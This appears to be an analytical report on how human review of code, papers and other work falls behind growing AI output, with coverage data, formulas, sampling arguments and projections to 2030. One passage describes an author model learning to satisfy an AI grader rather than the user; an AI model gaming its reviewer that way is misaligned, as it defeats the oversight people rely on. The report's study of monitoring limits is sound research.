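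The study's comparisons count against another explanation for the fall, that AI-written code needed less discussion. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. This suggests that reviewers were short of time for all code, rather than approving AI code with little review because they trusted it. However, the label wasn't assigned at random, and review bots wrote about half of all comments, so they may have raised some points that people would otherwise have made.

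### Delay came first

Completion times rose before coverage reached its lowest level. During 2025, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to completion for merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because more pull requests skipped substantive review, not because reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests that did receive a substantive review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

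Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Part of the fall in coverage was therefore the company's choice rather than a result of overworked reviewers. If the company no longer wanted a person to look at some changes, those changes drop out of V, and human coverage of the rest was higher than 68%. This does not establish whether AI review is an adequate substitute.

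The net growth factor at this company was about 1.9 a year, if the increases in volume and reviewers are both measured from the middle of the early-2025 baseline to April 2026. This is well below the 3.0 to 4.5 for merged code per engineer at Anthropic, partly because one series counts pull requests and the other counts lines.

The data also come from only one company, where conditions were unusually favourable for AI. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools, had many new projects, and gave its engineers a public target for output. He and colleagues consider their productivity estimates closer to an upper bound than an industry average. A firm whose output grew more slowly would need less extra review, but its coverage could still fall just as fast if it also hired fewer people.

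### Did the code get worse?

The study found no sign of a sudden increase in defects getting through review. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. These developers seem to have been busier in general afterwards, rather than especially busy fixing bugs.

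This is weak evidence about quality. The share of reversals can fall just because the total number of pull requests rises, and reversals per developer still grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Someone also has to notice a defect before they can reverse or fix it, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. The follow-up checks covered only 7 and 14 days, whereas McIntosh and colleagues counted defects for six months after each release. Without records of which files changed, He and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the pull request before it.

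Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than new features or maintenance. The extra fixes may have cleared up old problems that nobody had had time for, which would be good news, or they may have repaired new AI-written code. The company's issue tracker might have shown which, but the data did not include it.

Evidence from public code is just as ambiguous. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Rahman and Shihab found that developers later change agent-written code less often than human-written code. But when developers do change agent-written code, they correct it more often than they adapt it to a new purpose.

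### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pressure in 2,135 public code projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They separated out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, because their owners evidently use automation to submit work in bulk.

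| Pull requests from | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts, no AI detected | 78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Other accounts, AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| The 42 high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The review rate for ordinary pull requests hardly changed. Pull requests with detected AI use had a lower rate in most months, by a median of about eight percentage points. Weighting projects by contributors instead of pull requests removes this gap, so a few busy projects with little review may explain it.

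Across all three groups, the review rate fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Nearly all of this fall comes from the high-volume accounts, whose share of merged pull requests rose from 5% to 15%. However, in projects that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, not much below the 2024 rate. The drop to 20% mostly reflects new or less active projects that entered the data later. Bodkin and colleagues defined high-volume accounts by volume and did not check whether AI wrote their code.

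The formula did not really fail here, because review capacity grew too. The number of people submitting pull requests to these projects roughly quadrupled, from about 9,600 to 37,900 a quarter, while the number of pull requests per person stayed at about seven. If the number of reviewers grew roughly in step, the formula predicts little change in the share of items reviewed. The company studied by He and colleagues had twice as many pull requests per reviewer, and its coverage fell.

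In the open-source projects, the median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If people wrote the same number of comments as before, the rate of comments per thousand lines would fall to 1 / 2.83, or about 35%, of its earlier level. By June 2026, the actual rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the others, or 44% for the two together when weighted by lines of code.

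That is a fairly good match, but the test can't be very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the growth in code runs from 2.10 to 3.64 times, which gives predictions between 27% and 48%. The calculation also compares a median for 337 regular contributors with a comment rate pooled over tens of thousands of pull requests, and one can change without the other.

Totals from the same study give a different prediction. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of lines in reviewed pull requests rose 4.4-fold, excluding high-volume accounts, while the number of active project members rose 2.5-fold. Lines per member therefore rose by only 77%. If attention per member had stayed fixed, the comment rate would have fallen to 57% of its earlier level. The measured rate fell to 46%, so by this calculation members commented somewhat less than before. But the early count probably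 misses people who have since left their organisations, in which case membership grew less than 2.5-fold and the prediction should be below 57%.

### What comments can and can't show

Comments per thousand lines fell more sharply than comments per reviewed pull request because pull requests grew. The average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026 where the researchers detected no AI, and 770 where they did. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter in both groups, from about 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewers still engaged with individual changes, but the number of comments didn't increase with the size of those changes.

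Whether this is a problem depends on what the additional lines contain. The line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers may sensibly skip, as well as tests and padding, which may need little discussion. If most of the additional code is like this, comments per line could halve without any loss of useful scrutiny. The researchers capped each pull request at 20,000 lines to limit the effect of huge changes, but that still leaves room for a lot of generated code.

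Comments can also disappear for reasons unrelated to attention. A reviewer might read a clear, correct change carefully and have nothing to say, or an AI reviewer might have raised the point first. But a person can also leave a trivial comment without understanding the change. Bodkin and colleagues therefore describe the decline only as "suggestive" of reduced attention.

The mix of projects matters less. In the 332 projects that had at least five pull requests in every quarter, the review rate for pull requests without detected AI rose from 78% to 82%. Comments per thousand lines still fell to 52% of the early-2024 rate on those pull requests and to 36% on AI-assisted ones. New projects with careless reviewers therefore can't explain the whole decline.

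It is harder to tell how much of the change is due to AI. The researchers found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026. They relied on marks such as an agent's name in a commit message, but some tools leave none, and developers who paste in AI-written code usually won't add one. The group labelled "no AI detected" must therefore contain much AI-assisted work. This might be why its comment rate moved towards the AI group's, and it makes the difference between the two groups a poor measure of AI's effect.

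### Pull requests written by agents

Several other studies from 2026 use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents wrote or helped write on GitHub in 2025. Their results on human review differ widely.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted recorded reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) checked whether anyone other than the author had reviewed or commented on a merged pull request. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked for any human comment on pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars.

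| Study | Pull requests | Share with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 by agents | 84% |
| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 by agents, in projects that also had human-written ones in the sample | 70% |
| Duma and colleagues | 5,574 by people, in those same projects | 69% |
| Gao and colleagues | 19,263 merged, by people working with AI | 79% |
| Gao and colleagues | 4,751 merged, opened from an agent's own account | 2% |
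| Gao and colleagues | 140,042 merged, by people, no AI label | 20% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048 closed, by agents | 11% |

Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. Another 23% had reviews only from AI, so 84% had no recorded human review. But in projects where the sample included both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed about 30% of each. The type of review differed. When a person took part, an AI reviewer usually did too, and over a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool.

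Gao and colleagues found a much larger gap between AI-assisted and ordinary pull requests. Most of the gap comes from contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. Other people reviewed or commented on only 13% of these contributors' merged AI-assisted pull requests, which took about four hours to merge on average. People may use AI mainly for easy tasks, an explanation the researchers raise but did not test. Some contributors may also have checked the agent's work before opening the pull request under their own name, which would leave no record. When an agent uses its own account, a comment from the person directing it does count, which may help explain why that figure is only 2%.

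Errors in the labels are probably too small to explain such differences. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that an agent had made substantive changes in 89% of 325 audited merged pull requests attributed to agents in AIDev. The choice of tools may matter more. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex accounts for 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests that Duma and colleagues analysed, so their overall figures largely describe how people used one product in 2025.

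These studies show that agent-written code often enters public projects without a recorded human review. They can't show that coverage fell as output grew, because none of them tracks review rates in the same projects over time, and a project with 20% coverage may never have had more.

### Peer review

Scientific conferences have better data over time, and their reviewers are easier to count. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. It estimates that the 2026 conference needed 184,000 hours of reviewing, based on about three reviews per paper and an assumed two hours per review.

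Conferences have so far maintained coverage by recruiting more reviewers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) compares submissions with lists of reviewers at two conferences. At NeurIPS, submissions grew by 38% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by 50%. At ICLR, the number of reviewers doubled over the same period. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives ICLR's official counts for 2026.

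| ICLR | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Listed reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| Reviewers per submission | 1.23 | 1.58 | 1.11 |

The conference gained capacity in 2025 and lost the entire gain in 2026, though the way it counts submissions may vary a little between years. The temporary gain resembles the one-off increases in Naito's model, which only postpone the crossover. Coverage didn't fall in 2026, since each paper still received about four reviews, but the 18,054 reviewers had to write more than four each.

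The 2025 rule only loosely tied the number of reviewers to the number of papers. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author who could review, according to the conference's own count, which Arbuzov and colleagues cite. Others shared a reviewer, because one qualified author can cover several papers. For 2027, when submissions look likely to exceed 60,000, the conference has limited new authors to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

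Recruiting more reviewers can also shift the shortage to area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions. These chairs must be senior enough to judge the reviews, so they are harder to find than reviewers. ICLR had 11.6 submissions per listed area chair in 2024 and 14.1 in 2025, even though the number of reviewers per paper had risen. At NeurIPS, the ratio rose from 11.2 to 13.0. The lists of chairs therefore grew more slowly than submissions, though these ratios don't measure how many papers each chair handled.

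A completed review may also represent less human attention than it once did. ICML, another large conference, had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, and prohibited some of the reviewers from using AI. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents in that group said they had used it anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). They may have used it only to polish their wording, not to judge the papers, but counts of human reviews probably still overstate unaided human work.

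Journals can protect their reviewers by rejecting many papers before outside review, which conferences seldom do. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice at *Organization Science*, a management journal where submissions rose 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25. Heavily AI-written papers accounted for a large part of the increase. After the release of ChatGPT, editors sent reviewers 56% of the papers with little or no AI writing in the abstract, but only 30% of those with mostly AI-written abstracts.

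Lower coverage of AI-written papers therefore resulted mainly from triage. Editors judged these papers weaker, probably without knowing how they had been written. AI use itself may not have been the reason, because the difference between papers with more and less AI writing was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared papers by the same authors. An editor still looked at every submission that passed the initial checks, so in a sense the journal kept its coverage at 100% but gave many papers a shallower review. Editors now have to screen all of the additional submissions.

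## Can AI reviewers, machine checks or sampling make up the shortfall?

The editors of *Organization Science* protected their reviewers by looking briefly at every paper and sending on only some of them. An AI reviewer could do the same job for AI output, reading everything and passing a fraction f to people. If each of those items takes the usual review time L, the demand for human review falls from V × L to

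V × f × L

People can keep up only if f is no larger than C / (V × L), which is the original coverage formula. The AI reviewer therefore chooses which items people read and decides the rest on its own, but it doesn't increase the number that people can read.

As V grows, f has to shrink at the same rate. Suppose output quadruples every year for the team from the earlier examples, which has 1,000 hours a week for 30-minute reviews.

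| Years elapsed | Outputs per week | Largest possible f | Passed to people | Settled by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 25% | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 6.3% | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 128,000 | 1.6% | 2,000 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 2,048,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,046,000 |

An AI reviewer that always passes 10% of outputs on to humans gains the team 1.7 years before demand exceeds capacity again. The requirement is probably stricter than the table shows, because a good AI reviewer passes on the hard cases. If those take an hour each, every value of f in the table halves.

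How far f can shrink depends on whether a person has to look at each error the AI reviewer finds. Suppose a person does, 5% of outputs contain an error, and the AI reviewer finds them all with no false alarms. Then f can't fall below 5%, and the team runs out of time after 2.2 years. If the AI reviewer also flags 5% of the good outputs, f is almost 10% and the team runs out of time after 1.7 years.

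To go further, either the error rate has to fall or the AI reviewer has to send faulty work straight back to the agent that wrote it. Sending work back is quite practical for code, but people would then see only the cases that the two AI systems couldn't resolve, and none of the errors that both missed.

### How much do AI reviewers catch?

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. The company later tested the tool on the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that it would have stopped about a third of them before they reached users.

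The tool probably catches more than a third of all bugs, because the ones in the analysis had already slipped past the company's existing checks and were probably harder than average to spot. Still, it would have missed two thirds of those bugs, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms it raises. If incidents otherwise grow in proportion to output, and output quadruples yearly, preventing a third of them offsets about three and a half months of growth. The company also describes human code review as a new bottleneck, even though the automated reviewer now checks everything.

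The result may not carry over to code that Claude writes. Anthropic describes the bugs in the analysis as mistakes its engineers missed in their own code, but Claude now writes most of the code the company merges, so the author and the reviewer are usually models from the same family. If Claude misunderstands a function's purpose when writing it, a closely related model could easily make the same mistake when reviewing it.

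Shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding more AI reviewers. If two reviewers each miss a share m of errors, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are independent, r is 0 and only 4% of errors get past both. If r is 0.5, 12% do. If r is 1, the figure is 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. A company that simply multiplies the miss rates together assumes that r is 0, which is optimistic for two copies of one model. Using models from different developers should lower r, and so should giving the reviewer separate evidence, such as the results of running the code.

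An author model might also learn to satisfy the reviewer. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. This is one person's impression of one model, but the mechanism is plausible wherever developers train models against AI graders. Training removes only the errors that the grader detects, so a reviewer that resembles the grader would do much worse on new work than its record on old bugs suggests.

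### Should people check AI output at all?

The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that AI should both write and review code. In his view, review works only when author and reviewer operate at similar speeds. Otherwise, he says, reviewers burn out and cut corners until they approve everything. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he wants automated verification for AI-generated research papers too. In the model, this sets f to zero. There is no shortage of reviewers because nobody asks people to review anything, so human coverage is zero by design.

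Naito answers such proposals by arguing that a probabilistic system's verification must itself be verified. An organisation can use a second AI system to check the first, and a third to check the second, but if a person is accountable for the result, the chain must end with a person, whose hours are limited. Someone who approves work because an unverified AI verifier accepted it is certifying something nobody has reviewed.

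Monperrus and Naito agree that people can't read everything. Monperrus shows that an AI reviewer would be fast enough, but not that it would be right. Naito's chain doesn't have to end with somebody reading every output, because people can test an AI reviewer on several hundred cases where they already know the answer, and the effort doesn't grow with V. Naito recommends something similar for human reviewers, who would be audited periodically with deliberately inserted errors. His objection is much stronger on accountability, because a good overall test result for the AI reviewer doesn't allow a patent examiner to claim that they examined a particular application.

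Romanchuk and Bondar have a different worry, which applies when people stay involved. They argue that each additional automated signal draws reviewers away from the work, because reading "all checks passed" is quicker than reading the code. Over time, reading the code stops being a normal part of review, and the team's real review capacity shrinks even if it has as many people and hours as before. In the model, an automated reviewer would lower C as well as f. If it halved the demand for human review but also halved the time people spent on the code, the team would gain nothing.

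They derive this from assumptions about people under time pressure, not from data. At the company that He and colleagues studied, substantive human review declined while automated review spread, but the workload per reviewer doubled over the same period, so the records can't separate the effect of automated review from that of the heavier workload. The tool's design probably matters a lot, because a busy reviewer has a reason to move on after a message that no problems were found, but a reason to open the file after a warning about a specific line.

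Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways to deal with the shortfall. An organisation can run fewer agents, let the system act alone and accept liability for the results, or make somebody responsible for a whole batch of decisions instead of each one. Monperrus's proposal amounts to letting the system act alone. Making somebody responsible for a batch is a compromise, but that person needs some evidence about the batch.

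### When a computer can check the result

Formal proof removes much of the dispute, because the checker follows fixed rules instead of making a judgment. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, a computer checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note instead of a paper and released the proof itself only as Lean code.

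The code ran to 17 million lines. At the 200 to 400 lines an hour that code reviewers manage, one person working full time would need 20 to 40 years to read it. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for doing so:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
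- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and produced the same exported proof.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including ones that third parties had written in different programming languages.

Computers did most of the work of checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that one independent checker checked the whole export in about 28 minutes. Experts needed to judge only the statement and the definitions behind it, which they could do in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement 16 months before the proof appeared. People therefore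 had as much to review as they would have had for a proof of a thousand lines.

This case shows why Naito leaves fields with mechanical checks out of his analysis. The chain of verifiers here ends without a person reading the output. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Separately written checkers are also much less likely to share a mistake than two copies of a language model. The communities ran the checks on an inert export, so any malicious code in the proof's source files could not have interfered.

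People can have a valid proof without understanding why the theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof, which may take much longer than a day.

Most AI output is harder to check this way because nobody has written down exactly what would make it correct. The Riemann hypothesis is a short statement that mathematicians had agreed on for over a century, whereas a payment system has hundreds of requirements, some of which are known only to the people who asked for it. Romanchuk and Bondar note that passing the existing tests doesn't show that the tests are sufficient or that the change does what people intended. A formal proof has the same limitation because it shows only that the program meets its specification.

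The Lean website describes two projects that work within this limit. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of a model of the software, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers only the model, so confidence in the production code still depends partly on testing. In Tau Ceti, a project to build a library of formal mathematics, people set the direction, AI contributors write and review the code, and Lean checks the proofs. This is close to what Monperrus wants, except that Lean, rather than another language model, does the final check on a proof. But Lean can't check whether a definition captures the concept mathematicians intended, so a wrong definition could pass both the AI reviewers and Lean.

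In the model, formal checking lets people review specifications instead of outputs. How much this helps depends on how many outputs each specification covers. If every output needs its own specification, and reading a specification takes 10 minutes while reviewing an output takes 30, demand for human review falls by two thirds. With output quadrupling every year, that delays the crossover by about nine and a half months. If a single specification covers thousands of outputs, as when agents keep rewriting the same function to make it faster, people read it once and V can grow without adding to their work.

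### When there is no test

Computers cannot check some kinds of work, such as choosing which research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's research programme, measures how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then revise their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

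The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and almost all the models scored in that range. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

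The benchmark is small, and it measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would have led to useful results. The human figure was also calculated after discussion and filtering, before which the researchers' estimated agreement was just 53%. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 scored 69% on a separate set of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and the models may put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers its question. But the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol suggest that general progress in AI alone may not close the gap.

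Models do far better at research when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended research problems and used the same AI coder to run all the experiments they designed. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power, though the uncertainty is wide (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

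Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, partly so that they could judge methods by an objective test rather than a fallible person's opinion. A benchmark can still be a poor proxy for what people care about, so they also tested the best methods in conversations and on benchmarks the agents hadn't worked with. Where no such test exists, an AI reviewer is much harder to trust as a filter. If it chose no better than chance, the fraction f that it passed to people would amount to a random sample.

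### What a random sample can establish

A random sample is quite useful if people know that it is random. Suppose a share p of all outputs contain a fault. The chance that a random sample of n outputs contains none is

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of outputs were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faulty outputs about 5% of the time. So if reviewers check 300 random outputs and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n outputs with no faults, the limit is roughly 3 / n.

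Falling coverage hardly matters for measuring a fault rate, because this calculation doesn't depend on the total volume. Checking 300 outputs takes the team in the example 150 hours, or 15% of its weekly capacity, whether the AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a week or a million.

If a sample with no faults puts the upper limit on the fault rate at 1%, there could be up to 100 faults among 10,000 outputs or 10,000 among a million, though there may be none. An organisation that wants to rule out more than 100 faults a week therefore needs a larger sample as its output grows.

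| Outputs per week | Faults that a clean sample of 300 can't rule out | Clean sample needed to rule out more than 100 faults | Review hours for that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

Every sample in the third column is 3% of the outputs, so this goal requires reviewing a constant share of them. With output quadrupling every year, the team won't have enough hours to do this after about two and a half years.

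The right goal depends on the work. A company that uses AI to write product descriptions can reasonably aim for a fault rate. Where a single failure can do severe harm, the number of failures matters more. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

The 1% limit also assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only a share d, the limit becomes 3 / (n × d). With d at 50%, roughly the share that Kemerer and Paulk's developers found in their own code, a clean sample of 300 rules out only fault rates above 2%. One way to estimate d is to plant known errors, as in Naito's audits. If reviewers find 20 of 40 planted errors, d is about 50%, assuming that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Planting errors may also help reviewers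 stay alert, since people tend to miss faults they rarely encounter.

Sampling works best for faults that are fairly common. Naito cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases, a rate he describes as low enough for individual errors to escape notice but high enough for them to add up. A random sample of 300 would contain four or five of these on average and would have only about a 1% chance of containing none. If a catastrophic fault occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including one, even though a million outputs would contain about ten.

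An organisation can partly make up the shortfall by reviewing every high-stakes output and sampling the rest. This is much better than sampling everything equally, but the number of high-stakes outputs may grow too. If they make up 5% of a total that quadruples every year, and the team also checks 300 of the other outputs each week, the team can review every high-stakes output for only about two years.

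Sampling also gives people a way to check an AI reviewer. Finding no faults in a sample of 300 outputs that it approved would indicate that no more than about 1% of its approvals are faulty. Someone who takes responsibility for a batch, as Romanchuk and Bondar suggest, could hold the batch until its sample comes back clean. The result applies only to the set of outputs that was sampled, so a new model or a new kind of task needs a new sample. An organisation that produces 20 kinds of output and wants this assurance for each needs 6,000 reviews, or three weeks of the team's time, every time it changes the model. Developers now release models so often that these reviews could become a substantial part of the team's work.

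Reviewing a sample of outputs can't correct faults in the ones nobody opened, and it can't replace a decision about a particular person. If a face-recognition system wrongly identifies someone, a 99% accuracy rate doesn't help that person. Sampling also couldn't satisfy the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm each biometric match.

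## What do the models imply for the years to 2030, and which assumptions decide it?

The number of outputs that people don't review depends on how much faster output grows than review capacity. The best starting point for a projection is the company that He and colleagues studied. In April 2026, people reviewed 68% of its pull requests, and 21% received a substantive review, with at least one written comment. The projection needs only one other number, the net growth factor, which is the factor by which demand for review grows each year divided by the factor by which capacity grows. Each year's coverage is the previous year's coverage divided by the net growth factor.

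| April | Any human review, factor 1.3 | Any human review, factor 2 | Any human review, factor 4 | Substantive review, factor 1.3 | Substantive review, factor 2 | Substantive review, factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 68% | 68% | 68% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2027 | 52% | 34% | 17% | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| 2028 | 40% | 17% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 2029 | 31% | 9% | 1.1% | 10% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
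| 2030 | 24% | 4% | 0.3% | 7% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

These calculations show what would happen if one growth factor held for four years, but the company's records cover only 28 months.

A factor of 1.3 would apply to a scientific conference whose submissions grew as fast as ICLR's, by about 43% a year, while its review capacity grew by only 10%. A factor of 2 is close to the company's recent rate of about 1.9. A factor of 4 is within Anthropic's range of 3.0 to 4.5 for merged code per engineer. Applying it to an ordinary software company assumes that the company catches up with one of the heaviest users of AI and that its engineers spend no more time on review than they do now.

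The projected shares of pull requests with any human review are probably too low. A silent approval can take a few seconds, and reviewers at this company gave roughly twice as many when their workload doubled. If silent approvals grew as fast as output, they would still cover about 47% of pull requests in 2030. With a factor of 2, about 48% would then have some human review, instead of 4%.

Reviewers could probably manage this. The median reviewer writes about three commented reviews a month. If those are the 21%, each reviewer also gives about seven silent approvals a month, and 16 times as many would be about five per working day. With a factor of 4, it would be about 80 per working day, and an approval would no longer be much evidence about the code. Substantive review is therefore more useful to project.

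### Which assumptions matter most?

An error in the starting value changes every later value by the same ratio. With a growth factor of 2, if the company had started at 42% instead of 21%, coverage in 2030 would be 2.6% instead of 1.3%. An error in the growth factor compounds, so if the true factor is 2.4 instead of 2, coverage is a sixth lower than projected after one year and about half the projected value after four.

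The factor of 2 combines several assumptions. From early 2025 to April 2026, the company's output grew about 2.7-fold a year and its number of reviewers about 1.4-fold. The base case uses 2.8 and 1.4. It also assumes that the load per item stays constant, that every pull request needs review, and that a shortage of reviewers doesn't slow output. Each row below changes one assumption and shows the resulting substantive coverage in April 2030, which is 1.3% in the base case.

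| Assumption | Less favourable case | Coverage | More favourable case | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether review holds output back | It doesn't (base case) | 1.3% | Nothing merges without substantive review | 100% |
| Growth of output | 4.6-fold a year | 0.2% | 2-fold a year | 5.0% |
| Share of output that needs review | All of it (base case) | 1.3% | 10% | 13% of that share |
| Load per item | Rises 40% a year | 0.3% | Falls 20% a year | 3.2% |
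| Growth of capacity | None | 0.3% | 1.6-fold a year | 2.2% |
| Starting value | 10.5% | 0.7% | 42% | 2.6% |

In the formula, a given percentage change in the growth factor of output, load or capacity has an equally large effect on coverage, though growth in capacity raises coverage and growth in the other two lowers it. Output ranks above load and capacity because its plausible range is wider. Its high value of 4.6 matches the growth of Google's API traffic, and its low value of 2 represents a marked slowdown.

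The evidence doesn't settle whether load per item is rising or falling. The 40% rise is the top of the range Naito assumes, and the 20% fall represents steady improvement in review tools. These cases differ by a factor of nine in 2030, yet load per item is the quantity that software companies have measured least.

The base case already uses a generous assumption about capacity, that the number of reviewers grows 1.4-fold a year and almost quadruples by 2030. If the company stopped adding reviewers, its net growth factor would rise from 2 to 2.8. The favourable case of 1.6 is close to the average growth in ICLR's reviewer list from 2024 to 2026, but a conference can ask its authors to review, while a company has to hire people or take them off other work.

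Managers decide what share of output needs review. Exempting 90% of pull requests would raise coverage of the remainder tenfold, if reviewers spent all their time on it. That would offset a little over three years of growth if output doubles every year. To keep coverage at 21% indefinitely, the company would have to halve every year the share that needs review, so only one pull request in 16 would need it by 2030.

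Whether the company lets review limit its output has the largest effect. To keep substantive coverage at 21%, output could grow only as fast as review capacity, reaching 3.8 times the April 2026 level by 2030 instead of 61 times. If the company required substantive review of everything, it would immediately have to cut output to 21% of the April 2026 level. Four years later, with almost four times as many reviewers, it would still merge about a fifth less than in April 2026. Few companies would choose this for ordinary software while their competitors merged unreviewed code.

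At this company, review slowed output only slightly. He et al. found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than comparable ones, but the share that eventually merged hardly changed. The company later reduced the delay by sending more changes through automatic approval.

### What could slow output?

Computing power limits output because agents can't run without it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that computing power grows between 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold a year, depending on what the group counts. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

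Growth in raw computing power seems to have slowed. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

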